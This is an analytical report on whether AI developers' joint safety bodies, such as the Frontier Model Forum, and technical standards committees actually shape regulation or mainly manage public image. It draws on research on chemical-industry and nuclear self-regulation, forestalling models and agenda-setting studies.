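# Do AI developers' shared safety forums and standards bodies shape regulation or mainly manage public positioning?

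## The bodies, their members and their powers

Companies that build advanced AI compete for customers, engineers and computing power, but also work together on safety. Over the past decade they have set up forums, partnerships and coalitions that publish guidance on building and testing AI, and their employees sit on the committees that write international and European technical standards. The best known of these bodies is the Frontier Model Forum, which six large American companies fund and govern. "Frontier" models are, roughly, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the moment. The Partnership on AI also includes charities and universities. On the formal standards committees, countries hold the votes.

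People who follow AI policy disagree about whether this activity changes the rules that developers live under or mainly changes how the public and officials see them. The disagreement has become more pressing since September 2026, when news emerged that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees US brokers (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they meant to go ahead without government oversight. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same reporting, includes a sceptical second-hand remark from an anonymous person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, who said that companies and policymakers sometimes answer worries about risk by founding a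 new institution.

### Self-regulation, co-regulation and capture

In self-regulation, an industry writes rules and applies them to itself, with no law compelling it. AI companies regulate themselves when they agree to test, before release, whether new models could help someone build biological weapons, whether or not anyone checks that they do. In co-regulation, lawmakers set the goals and a private body writes or applies the detailed rules under public supervision. The United States regulates stockbrokers this way. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, writes rules for its member firms and can fine or expel them, while the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves those rules and reviews the penalties.

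A voluntary standard sets requirements that nobody has to meet when it is published. Years later, a legislature may refer to it in a law, a contract or a customer such as a government buyer may require it, or a court may treat it as evidence of what a careful company does.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation and actively seek it. The state can pay subsidies, keep new firms out, hold back substitute products and fix prices, none of which a company can do alone. A small industry gains a lot from such favours and can organise to win them, while the cost is spread across millions of consumers, each of whom loses too little to make a fight worthwhile.

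Stigler's argument implies that an AI developer that asks for regulation may be serving its own interest as much as one that fights it, since licences and audits burden small rivals more heavily. But influence alone isn't capture; to show capture, one must also show that the public lost something. If company engineers design a better test for a dangerous capability and a regulator adopts it, the industry has shaped the rule and the public may well be better off.

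### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. In their joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised to identify best practices, support safety research and share information with one another and with governments. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to the news list on the Forum's *Publications* page. The Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), named the same six members in June 2026 in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives. The members do not include Elon Musk's xAI or any Chinese developer.

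The Forum is legally a 501(c)(6) organization, the US tax category for business leagues such as chambers of commerce. Member companies fund it through fees, and an operating board of their representatives oversees it, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page. The tax return for its first year, available on Siviq, a site that republishes the filings of American non-profits, lists one class of voting member. Each voting member appoints one director, so nobody outside the companies has a vote. The founders had promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", but the Forum's current description of its governance mentions only the executive director and the operating board.

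The directors whom companies send to the Frontier Model Forum are mostly policy staff. Of the six listed in the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), four have policy, public affairs or global affairs in their titles, and a fifth is Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. This may suggest that the companies treat the Forum as external relations. The evidence is weak, though, because the same departments often run a company's safety commitments, and the Forum's technical groups draw on other people. Its working group on biological risk, for example, met every two months with specialists from inside and outside the companies.

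The Forum's budget is modest. From July 2023 to June 2024 it took in $2 million in dues and spent just over $1 million, including about $202,000 on legal fees and $165,000 on advertising. Revenue the next year was $3 million. These totals fit a flat fee of $500,000 per company, with four founders paying in the first year and all six members in the second, but that is an inference from the arithmetic. Three million dollars is enough to fund a small secretariat but not independent testing of six companies' models, and the Forum depends on its members for technical knowledge. The separate AI Safety Fund holds $12 million from the founding companies and several philanthropies. It awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and a little over $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant supported a 322-question test that measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses.

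The legal form also matters because a 501(c)(6) may lobby without limit, whereas a 501(c)(3) charity may do only a restricted amount. The Forum states that it does not lobby at all, and its tax return is consistent with that, at least for the year it covers. In the data that Siviq publishes, the return has a tick against "only in-house lobbying", but on the form itself that box is for organisations whose in-house lobbying cost $2,000 or less, and a body that spent nothing can tick it. The Forum's accounts do not include its members' own lobbying.

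The Frontier Model Forum's written entry requirements are demanding. According to its *Membership* page, an applicant must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing their risks, and have review processes that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". It must also support outside safety research and commit to at least three years of funding. But the page lists no penalty for a member that later abandons its guidelines or releases a model in breach of them. The board would have to impose any penalty, and the offender and its competitors each hold a seat on it.

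The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This goes further than a general promise to cooperate, but Meserole describes the arrangement as voluntary. The Forum's other main product is written guidance, and it had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports by the end of July 2026.

### Partnerships and coalitions

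The Partnership on AI is older and much broader. According to its donations page, technology companies, civil society groups and academic institutions established it in 2016 with multi-year grants from Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google/DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. It is a 501(c)(3) charity, and its bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profit organisations. Its *Transparency and Governance* page states that partners contribute to its decisions but "never individually dictate" them. It had 128 partners in 16 countries by the end of 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024*.

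Unlike the Forum's structure, equal seats prevent the companies from outvoting everyone else, but the companies still have influence. The Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) shows that corporate contributions still pay for part of the work, and the Partnership's *Annual Report 2025* names Apple's director of AI research as board chair. The Partnership has since announced new board leadership from the BBC's research arm, the bank Capital One and the non-profit sector. It issues recommendations, convenes meetings and publishes policy reports, and a partner that ignores this work risks some embarrassment at most.

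MLCommons is an engineering consortium of chipmakers, cloud companies, AI developers and universities. It runs MLPerf, the standard set of speed tests for AI hardware and software, and since 2024 has published AILuminate, a benchmark that grades chatbots on how often they give hazardous answers. Companies that submit MLPerf results review one another's submissions, and the consortium can strike out a result that breaks the rules. The Forum lacks this power, which covers only claims about products and does not extend to decisions about releasing them.

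IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 as an advocacy group for open AI, meaning models and tools that outsiders can download, study and modify. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI were not on the member list, and ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* suggested that four of them might have stayed out because they belonged to the Forum. But Meta itself joined the Forum five months after the Alliance's launch. In February 2026 it also became a premier sponsor of the Coalition for Secure AI, a security standards project with more than 40 partner organisations. A large developer can therefore belong to several bodies at once and argue for different things in each.

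The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) works under OASIS Open, a private standards consortium. OASIS Open claims that formal standards bodies later ratify many of its standards and that governments refer to them in policy and procurement. The claim comes from a press release and gives no figures, but it describes how companies can influence government policy and procurement through documents they sponsor.

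### Formal standards committees

The international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, or SC 42 for short. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission created it in 2017 and own it jointly. Its voting members are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution, with one vote each. Companies can't vote, but they can offer employees as experts for a national body to nominate. The experts write the drafts, and their employers usually pay for their time, so an organisation that can spare several people for several years has an advantage well before any ballot. The committee's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. Auditors can certify companies against it.

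The European counterpart is JTC 21, which the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. National bodies vote there too, with votes weighted by country size. JTC 21 has a closer tie to the law because the European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Once the Commission cites such a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

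In the United States the public counterpart is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes guidance and measurement methods but does not regulate. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models and works with developers on a voluntary basis. The Forum joined a consortium of CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in February 2024. Four of the five public comments on the Forum's list of publications went to NIST, CAISI or the institute.

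| Body | Who votes | Who pays | Main products | Power over a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six companies, one director each | The same companies | Guidance, information sharing, grants | No published penalty |
| Partnership on AI | Board with equal company and non-profit seats | Companies and philanthropies | Recommendations, policy reports | None beyond reputation |
| MLCommons | Member organisations | Mainly corporate members | Speed and safety benchmarks | Can strike out a benchmark result |
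| AI Alliance | Member organisations, through its governing bodies | Member organisations | Open tools, advocacy | None beyond reputation |
| SC 42 | National standards bodies, one vote each | National bodies; employers of experts | International standards | None; auditors can withdraw a certificate |
| JTC 21 | National standards bodies, weighted votes | National bodies, EU funds; employers of experts | European standards, some for the AI Act | None; public authorities enforce the Act |
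| NIST and CAISI | No members; federal officials decide | US taxpayers | Guidance, model tests | None; not a regulator |

### What would count as shaping regulation

Hardly any of these bodies can punish anyone, so if they shape regulation, they do it through people who hold public power. They could do this in three ways. A body could lead officials to take up a problem or solution they would otherwise have passed over. It could contribute material that changes the wording of a law, code or standard. Finally, inspectors or auditors could use the body's test or threshold to decide who has complied.

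Meserole told the House subcommittee that he would refrain from advocating specific policy measures. He also advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information "rather than creating entirely new channels", and the existing channels include the Forum's own. If Congress had been considering a mandatory reporting system and dropped it because of that advice, the Forum would have shaped the agenda with little visible action and, by its own account, without lobbying. The testimony alone doesn't show that anything like this happened.

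It is hard to show that the Forum caused a change in regulation, because every member has its own policy staff who could have sent the same advice to the same officials. If a later statute resembles a Forum brief, both may also have drawn on the same research, or the companies may have described rules they already expected. Better evidence would be a draft that changed after the Forum commented on it, or an official's record of why a clause was added.

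To show that a body manages public positioning, one has to find that journalists, voters or legislators have come to think better of the developers while the developers' conduct and the law have stayed the same. Publicity doesn't prove this, since a body that does useful work also has reason to publicize it. The Forum spent $165,000 on advertising in its first year, but the sum is too small and the heading too broad to settle the question.

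A single body can shape regulation and manage public positioning with the same document. Suppose the Forum publishes a threshold at which a model's knowledge of biology calls for stronger safeguards. Two members tighten their procedures because of it, which improves safety. A state legislature copies the definition into a bill, so the Forum has influenced the bill's text. A committee elsewhere concludes that the industry is handling the problem and drops a stricter bill. This last effect, forestalling, is the hardest to classify. It affects regulation, but from the outside it looks just like positioning, because opinion has changed while the law has not, and there is no text to compare.

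## Why competing firms regulate themselves together

A company that joins a safety forum pays fees and commits staff time, and some of its engineers' knowledge reaches competitors. Economists who study polluting industries have several explanations for why companies join anyway, and these lead to different predictions about how much regulation the companies want. A company that hopes to prevent a new law wants less regulation, while one that hopes to burden its rivals may want more. A company that joins to protect its industry's reputation or learn from its peers may not care much either way.

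### A reputation that competitors share

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and hurt the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), cite figures from the industry's trade association showing that favourable opinion of American chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, while unfavourable opinion rose from 40% to 58%. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. An accident at a careless company therefore hurt the reputation of careful ones, which could do little about it alone.

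King and Lenox describe the industry's good name as a "reputational" commons. On a fishing ground, each boat gains by catching more, but all lose when the stock collapses. Similarly, a chemical company saves money by cutting corners, while its competitors bear part of the damage if something goes wrong. Lenox (2004) argues in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that because the whole industry bears much of the cost of failing to regulate itself, each firm is tempted to leave the effort to the others.

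The analogy with overfishing has an important limit, because overfishing depletes fish stocks whether or not anyone notices, while pollution hurts a chemical company's reputation only if people notice it. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can therefore protect its members by changing public perception without fixing the problem.

Trade associations seem to take on this role only under pressure. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found such codes only in industries that citizens and officials saw as lacking self-control, untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. That fits the reputational explanation, but legislatures are also most likely to regulate those industries.

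Some evidence suggests that the protection works. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King studied how much an accident at one US chemical company harmed the others. The harm grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the companies formed a self-regulatory institution. This decline alone doesn't show whether the plants had become safer or outsiders were just less worried.

### Doing enough to stop a law

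Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled forestalling by adapting the economic theory of market entry. In that theory, an established company might build an oversized factory so that a newcomer would earn too little to bother entering. In their model, the newcomer is the public, and "entry" means organising to win a law, which takes money and effort because people have to find one another, raise funds and persuade legislators. Companies overinvest in making the public better off so that a law would add too little to be worth organising for.

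In a simplified model, the companies first choose their voluntary measures, and the public then decides whether to organise for a law. B is the law's full value to the public, V is the value of the voluntary measures, and C is the cost of organising to win the law. The law would add B − V, so the public organises only if this is greater than C. The companies can prevent that by making V at least as large as B − C.

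Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law is worth 100 to the public and a campaign to pass it costs 30. If companies voluntarily adopt measures worth 70, the law would add only 30, which no longer exceeds the cost of the campaign. If the companies also lobby against the law and raise that cost to 60, voluntary measures worth 40 are enough to prevent it.

The voluntary measures also have to cost the companies less than the law would. If the law would cost them 90 and the measures 50, they save 40 by volunteering, but if the measures would cost 95, they are better off letting the law come.

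In the model, self-regulation gives the public 70 instead of the 100 it would have gained from a law. But the public would have spent 30 to get the law, so it breaks even while the companies save money. Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which self-regulation leaves nobody worse off, once you count what both sides would have spent on influencing policy. The public could come out ahead if the companies weren't sure how much the public's campaign would cost and did more than the minimum to be safe.

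It can also do much worse, as the following invented cases show. The law is worth 100 in each.

| Case | Cost of winning the law | Public's net gain if it won the law | Voluntary measures | What the public ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap campaign | 30 | 70 | Worth 70 | 70 |
| Companies lobby and make the campaign costlier | 60 | 40 | Worth 40 | 40 |
| Campaign costs more than the law is worth | 110 | None, so it does not try | None | 0 |
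| Cheap campaign, but the public overrates the measures | 30 | 70 | Look worth 70, are worth 20 | 20 |

Lobbying and self-regulation are therefore connected, although companies usually present them as separate activities. The harder it is to pass a law, the less the companies have to do voluntarily. A safety forum that never lobbies can still benefit from its members' lobbying, because it lowers the standard the forum has to meet.

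In the last case in the table, the public doesn't push for regulation because it mistakenly believes the measures are worth 70, and the companies have little reason to correct that belief. This is most likely where outsiders can't check what a voluntary measure achieves.

In the model, companies overinvest before the public decides whether to organise, and a chimney filter tends to stay in place once fitted. A promise to test or report is easier to withdraw, and if companies drop their promises after the campaign has ended, the public has to organise all over again.

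Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory against data on releases of toxic chemicals, using growth in the membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation. They found that companies cut their releases when the threat grew, as the model predicts. But where more people join conservation groups, companies may also face more demanding customers, neighbours and employees, so the threat of regulation may not explain the whole reduction.

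Governments sometimes help arrange voluntary agreements by offering companies technical assistance and good publicity for meeting an environmental goal. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, notes that earlier models treated these agreements as a cheap way to pre-empt regulation. In his more general model, they may instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has made an environmental tax impossible. The promises companies sign look the same in both situations, so one can't tell whether they forestalled a law without knowing whether it had a realistic chance of passing.

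### Costlier rules for rivals, and knowledge worth sharing

Companies can also profit from strict rules. A company that cuts pollution early may spur the government to set a tighter standard that raises its rivals' costs, which Innes and Sam (2008) list among the possible motives for voluntary cuts. They credit the underlying idea to Salop and Scheffman (1983). A company can come out ahead under a rule that hurts it if the rule hurts competitors more, because they then have to raise their prices or leave the market.

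Suppose, again with invented figures, that a compulsory audit costs $5 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on the audit, while a start-up with $20 million would spend 25%. The big company's advantage is larger if it already does the audit voluntarily, since the requirement then adds nothing to its costs.

How a company presents its voluntary programme helps distinguish an attempt to forestall regulation from an attempt to raise rivals' costs. A company trying to forestall regulation will present the programme as a reason not to legislate, whereas one trying to burden its rivals will offer it as a model for the statute. A large company could reasonably do both, forestalling rules that would constrain it and promoting rules it already meets.

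Some cooperation needs no such explanation. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* considers whether pollution is a symptom of wasteful production, which would let a company cut costs and emissions together. If so, companies can benefit from learning what their competitors have discovered. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American industry's main trade body at the time, held thousands of meetings a year where members could discuss problems. Large, well-known companies had a reason to share even hard-won knowledge with laggards, because a laggard's accident would damage them too.

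But pooled knowledge doesn't always reach the companies that need it most. In a study of 16 chemical plants cited by King and Lenox, Nash and Howard (1995) found that the industry's safety programme had the most influence on firms that already had their own environmental programme. Information flowed more easily among the advanced firms.

### Responsible Care, a programme without penalties

The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in 1989 in response to the chemical industry's collapsing reputation, and required every member to adopt it. The programme had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, covering matters from pollution to emergency planning. The codes specified which activities companies had to carry out but set no targets for results. King and Lenox observe that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste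 either by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment, but no outsider had to check it. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but at the time of King and Lenox's study it had never expelled one. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association was lenient partly because American antitrust law often restricts the penalties that competitors can impose on each other.

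A programme like this is open to adverse selection, in which companies with poor records have the strongest reason to join. Membership makes them look like everyone else, and after an accident or in a lawsuit they can cite it as evidence that they followed accepted practice. If the association can't keep such companies out, the public can infer less and less from membership. A separate problem is moral hazard, in which a company that was no worse than average when it joined may become less careful once membership has reduced the pressure on it.

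King and Lenox tested this with data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. The data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which larger manufacturing plants must report their emissions. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

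Members of Responsible Care were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than non-members, as one would expect of companies with a reputation to protect. They also polluted more than other firms in the same lines of business. This is the usual evidence for adverse selection in the programme, but it can't show that the founding participants joined to shield themselves from criticism, because they already belonged to the trade association when it made the programme compulsory. King and Lenox found no rush of heavy polluters into the programme in later years, and no exodus of cleaner companies. They also acknowledge that members may have seemed dirtier only because they reported their emissions more fully.

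Responsible Care doesn't appear to have sped up its members' improvement. In the simpler statistical comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because that method relies on companies that joined or left the programme, and few did during the period. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half in these years, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions while doing no better than companies outside the programme.

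Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, returned to the question using 1988–2001 data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms. Their main concern was that companies choose whether to join. A simple comparison makes the programme look worse than it is if struggling companies join to get help, and better than it is if the companies that join were going to clean up anyway.

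They dealt with this by looking for influences on membership that had no direct effect on a given plant's pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the study, gives an example. Local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make Dow more willing to join Responsible Care, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme too. But that pressure gives Dow no direct reason to change what it does in Louisiana, so if pollution there changes, membership is a plausible cause.

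On this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equals roughly four years of the usual decline. The exact size is uncertain because the earlier version found an increase in only some of its calculations, but neither version found an average reduction.

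A companion study, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), found a different result for accidents. It estimated that membership cut them by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3%. A second method, which matches each member plant with a similar non-member, gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100. The first estimate is more than four times the second, but even the smaller reduction implies savings of $180 million a year.

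One plausible reason the same programme cut accidents but not pollution is that an explosion injures a company's own workers, destroys its equipment and makes the news, while a steady release of chemicals may do none of these things. Companies that share a reputation have good reason to prevent the accidents that would damage it, but much less reason to act on harm that outsiders don't notice.

Critics had wanted outside certification for years, and the trade association's requirement for it took effect in 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, covers 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 and finds that the requirement had no statistically significant average effect on accidents. The requirement may have affected pollution, which the study didn't measure. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that outside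 audits will fix a weak programme.

### Nuclear power, with a regulator in the background

The most encouraging precedent comes from American nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced nuclear staff to review plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees drew on well over one hundred interviews to describe how safety practice, appalling before the accident, became far better, and he gave INPO much of the credit. His title refers to the companies' shared reputation, because another serious accident at any plant could have ended the business for all of them.

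INPO had advantages that Responsible Care lacked. King and Lenox, summarising Rees's work, write that its industry had fewer companies and that government regulation limited competition between them, so a company that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers to one that spent less. INPO could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and the NRC then carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

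Peer review had force because INPO could report a plant to the NRC. Reviewers from other companies knew what to look for, and plant managers knew that ignoring them could get the plant closed. INPO made few referrals, which is consistent with this explanation because an effective threat rarely has to be carried out.

The regulator's strength is open to dispute. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the American watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC chief who said in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". POGO was campaigning against the agency and chose quotations that supported its case. But if the official was even partly right, either peer review needed less support from the regulator than Rees believed or the industry was less safe than it looked.

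The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio supports the second possibility. Lochbaum (2017) describes how only a thin layer prevented a rapid loss of cooling water that could have caused an accident worse than Three Mile Island. Managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection because of the cost and the pressure to restart the reactor. This was discovered in 2002, more than two decades after INPO was founded. One near miss doesn't cancel the improvement Rees described, but it shows that neither peer review nor the regulator behind it stopped determined managers.

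Nuclear power is also a single case with no comparison group, so it is hard to separate INPO's effect from that of the new federal rules that followed Three Mile Island. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) offers a broader test. Short and Toffel studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which of those that promised to police themselves followed through. Plants were more likely to do so when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely if they had a history of breaking the rules. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement that deters.

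They also found that plants kept their promises more often when they had made them without an explicit threat of sanctions. This is slightly at odds with the forestalling model, in which firms act only because of the threat. The two may be compatible, because a manager who faces a specific penalty may promise whatever will avoid it, while regular inspection gives every manager a reason to keep the promise later. If that is right, regular inspection does more than an explicit threat to get promises kept.

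Most companies in a voluntary programme may be willing to follow the rules as long as others do. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, a summary of an Australian study of Responsible Care, notes that their cooperation may depend on someone forcing a minority of free riders to comply. Andrew King came to a similar view in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. In his account, effective programmes get coercive power from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, check compliance impartially, and give members a forum to revise the rules. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, gets that power from a federal agency.

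### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

AI developers share a reputation, much as chemical companies did. If one company's model caused a disaster, legislators would be unlikely to write a law for that company alone. The Frontier Model Forum's members also fit the pattern King and Lenox found, since they are large, well-known companies that would lose a great deal if the public turned against AI. The Forum's formal powers are closer to Responsible Care's than to INPO's, because it has no published penalty and no compulsory outside check.

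Adverse selection probably works differently in the Forum than in the chemical industry's association. Hundreds of companies could join the association, but only a few can meet the Forum's entry requirements. The more obvious danger is that an accident at a developer outside the Forum, such as xAI or a Chinese developer, could damage the members' standing. The Forum cannot discipline companies that haven't joined.

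Cooperation should be easier in a small group. The economist Mancur Olson argued that one or two members of such a group may value the common good enough to pay more than their share, and six companies can watch each other more easily than 160 can. But punishing a member is harder in a small group. If the Forum's members pay equal fees, as its accounts suggest, expelling one would cost it a sixth of its dues and leave it without a large part of the industry it claims to speak for.

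Competition makes the nuclear precedent less reassuring. An electricity company that closed a reactor for repairs in the 1980s did not usually lose its customers to a rival. An AI developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers, staff and investors within months. AI developers therefore have more reason than the nuclear companies had to cheat on a shared rule and to suspect each other of cheating.

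The American government also gives a safety forum much less support than the NRC gave INPO. CAISI, the federal testing centre, can't stop a company from releasing a model. If one company's engineers found another's safeguards seriously inadequate, they would have no equivalent of the NRC to call. Europe differs because public authorities there enforce the AI Act.

The largest gap is in measurement. King and Lenox could compare companies because federal law made plants report their emissions of each chemical every year in the same units. They remark that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no agreed equivalent of toxicity-weighted pounds. Developers run different tests under different conditions, and a shared benchmark such as AILuminate covers only one part of safety. Neither the public nor a legislature can therefore easily tell whether a voluntary commitment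 is worth 70 or 20, which makes the overrated measures in the forestalling example a practical worry.

Better data would solve only part of the problem. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries almost all firms tend to join a programme at the same time, which leaves researchers without a comparison group. Even if every developer published the same safety metrics each year, six members and a handful of very different outsiders would be too few for a study like those on Responsible Care.

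## How developers influence which AI risks lawmakers take up

Legislators can't compare AI developers' safety records the way King and Lenox compared chemical plants, so they rely on others, including the developers, to tell them which dangers need a law. Political scientists call this kind of influence agenda-setting because it affects which problems and solutions officials consider, before anyone drafts or votes on a bill.

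### How a risk reaches lawmakers

The possibility that a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon is at first one of dozens of things that might go wrong with AI. Anyone who wants lawmakers to act on it must persuade them that it is serious and that government could do something about it. Officials then need an expert account of how the danger arises, and the account they accept narrows the remedies. If the hardest part of making a weapon is fixing failed laboratory work, it makes sense to test whether models can help with that. If it is obtaining DNA, it makes more sense to screen orders at the companies that sell it, which hardly involves AI developers. Finally, officials need a proposal they could adopt soon, and a developer that already tests its models on laboratory work has one ready.

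The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of this process in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drawing on 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. He described three mostly independent streams. In the problem stream, officials notice that something is wrong, often because of a disaster or a worsening statistic. In the policy stream, specialists develop and criticise proposals, sometimes for years. The political stream consists of elections, changes in the national mood and pressure from organised groups. Major change becomes possible when the streams meet, during what Kingdon called a policy window. These windows rarely stay open for long, so people with a favourite proposal prepare it in advance and wait for a problem to attach it to.

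Kingdon also found that presidents, prominent legislators and the press do most to decide which subjects get attention, while researchers, career officials and other specialists work out the alternatives with little publicity. If that holds for AI, the Frontier Model Forum's technical briefs should affect which remedies lawmakers choose more than which problems they take up. The chief executive of a famous company is better placed to draw attention to a problem, because journalists report what he writes.

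Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argue in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists help legislators do more of what they already wanted to do. In their account, a legislator cares about more issues than her staff can handle, and a lobbyist who gives her policy analysis, political intelligence and draft text reduces the work needed to pursue one of them. This would explain why lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which is puzzling if their job is to change minds.

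Suppose, with invented numbers, that a senator's office has 60 spare hours a month. A bill on AI and biological weapons would take 80 hours, and so would a bill on AI in hiring, so the office can finish neither. If a developer's experts do 60 hours of the work on the weapons bill, the office needs only 20 hours to finish it, so it goes ahead. The office still doesn't take up the hiring bill, although nobody argued against it and the senator still thinks it is a good idea.

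Developers' influence over which risks lawmakers take up is hard to detect in voting records, because nobody has changed sides. It isn't necessarily regulatory capture, since the weapons bill may be the more urgent of the two.

### What policy experts have seen

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study of regulatory capture in American policy on general-purpose AI. They asked which outcomes would count as capture, which companies were influencing policy and how. The experts named agenda-setting more often than any other channel of influence.

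| Channel | Roughly what it means | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering attention towards some issues and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct appeals to policymakers | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence over researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Control over what policymakers get to know | 9 |
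| Cultural capture through status | Officials defer to people with prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence over news coverage | 7 |

The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. Even a strict law devoted to catastrophic risk could fit the last description if it crowded out everything else.

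The numbers show only how many experts mentioned a channel, and experts may readily think of one that has changed little. Agenda-setting is also a broad concept, since almost any public statement by a company could count as an attempt at it. Interviews like these can suggest which channels to investigate, but they can't establish that a particular bill would have been different without the companies' involvement.

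### What companies tell regulators in writing

Public comments offer a more direct record. American federal agencies generally must publish a proposed rule, invite written comments and consider them before issuing the final version. They also request information before they have proposed anything. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used these comments to study one worry about capture, that companies gain control over regulators through the volume and complexity of the information they submit.

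Tran and colleagues searched the federal government's official journal for AI-related notices and kept 40 proceedings, from 10 agencies, that had led to a government response such as a report or guidance. Of the 13,698 comments these drew, 2,664 remained after they removed comments under two pages, mass-campaign duplicates and supplementary attachments. They then used a language model to extract the citations. In a check against comments they had annotated by hand, about four in five of the citations it extracted were correct, and it found 81% to 90% of those present.

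A business comment of typical length contained about four citations. Comments of the same length from universities contained 2.4 times as many, those from civil society organisations 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times, and trade associations and coalitions 1.7 times. Only individuals cited less than businesses. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the business rate, while businesses mostly cited websites. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that industry can overwhelm regulators with information through comments alone.

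That conclusion is probably too generous to the companies. The original worry was about volume, which a comparison at equal length leaves out. A company could still send far longer submissions than a charity can. Tran and colleagues also excluded appended reports, where a company might put its data, and a developer that describes its own unpublished tests has nothing to cite. Their business category covers firms of every kind, so the averages may not describe the few that build frontier models.

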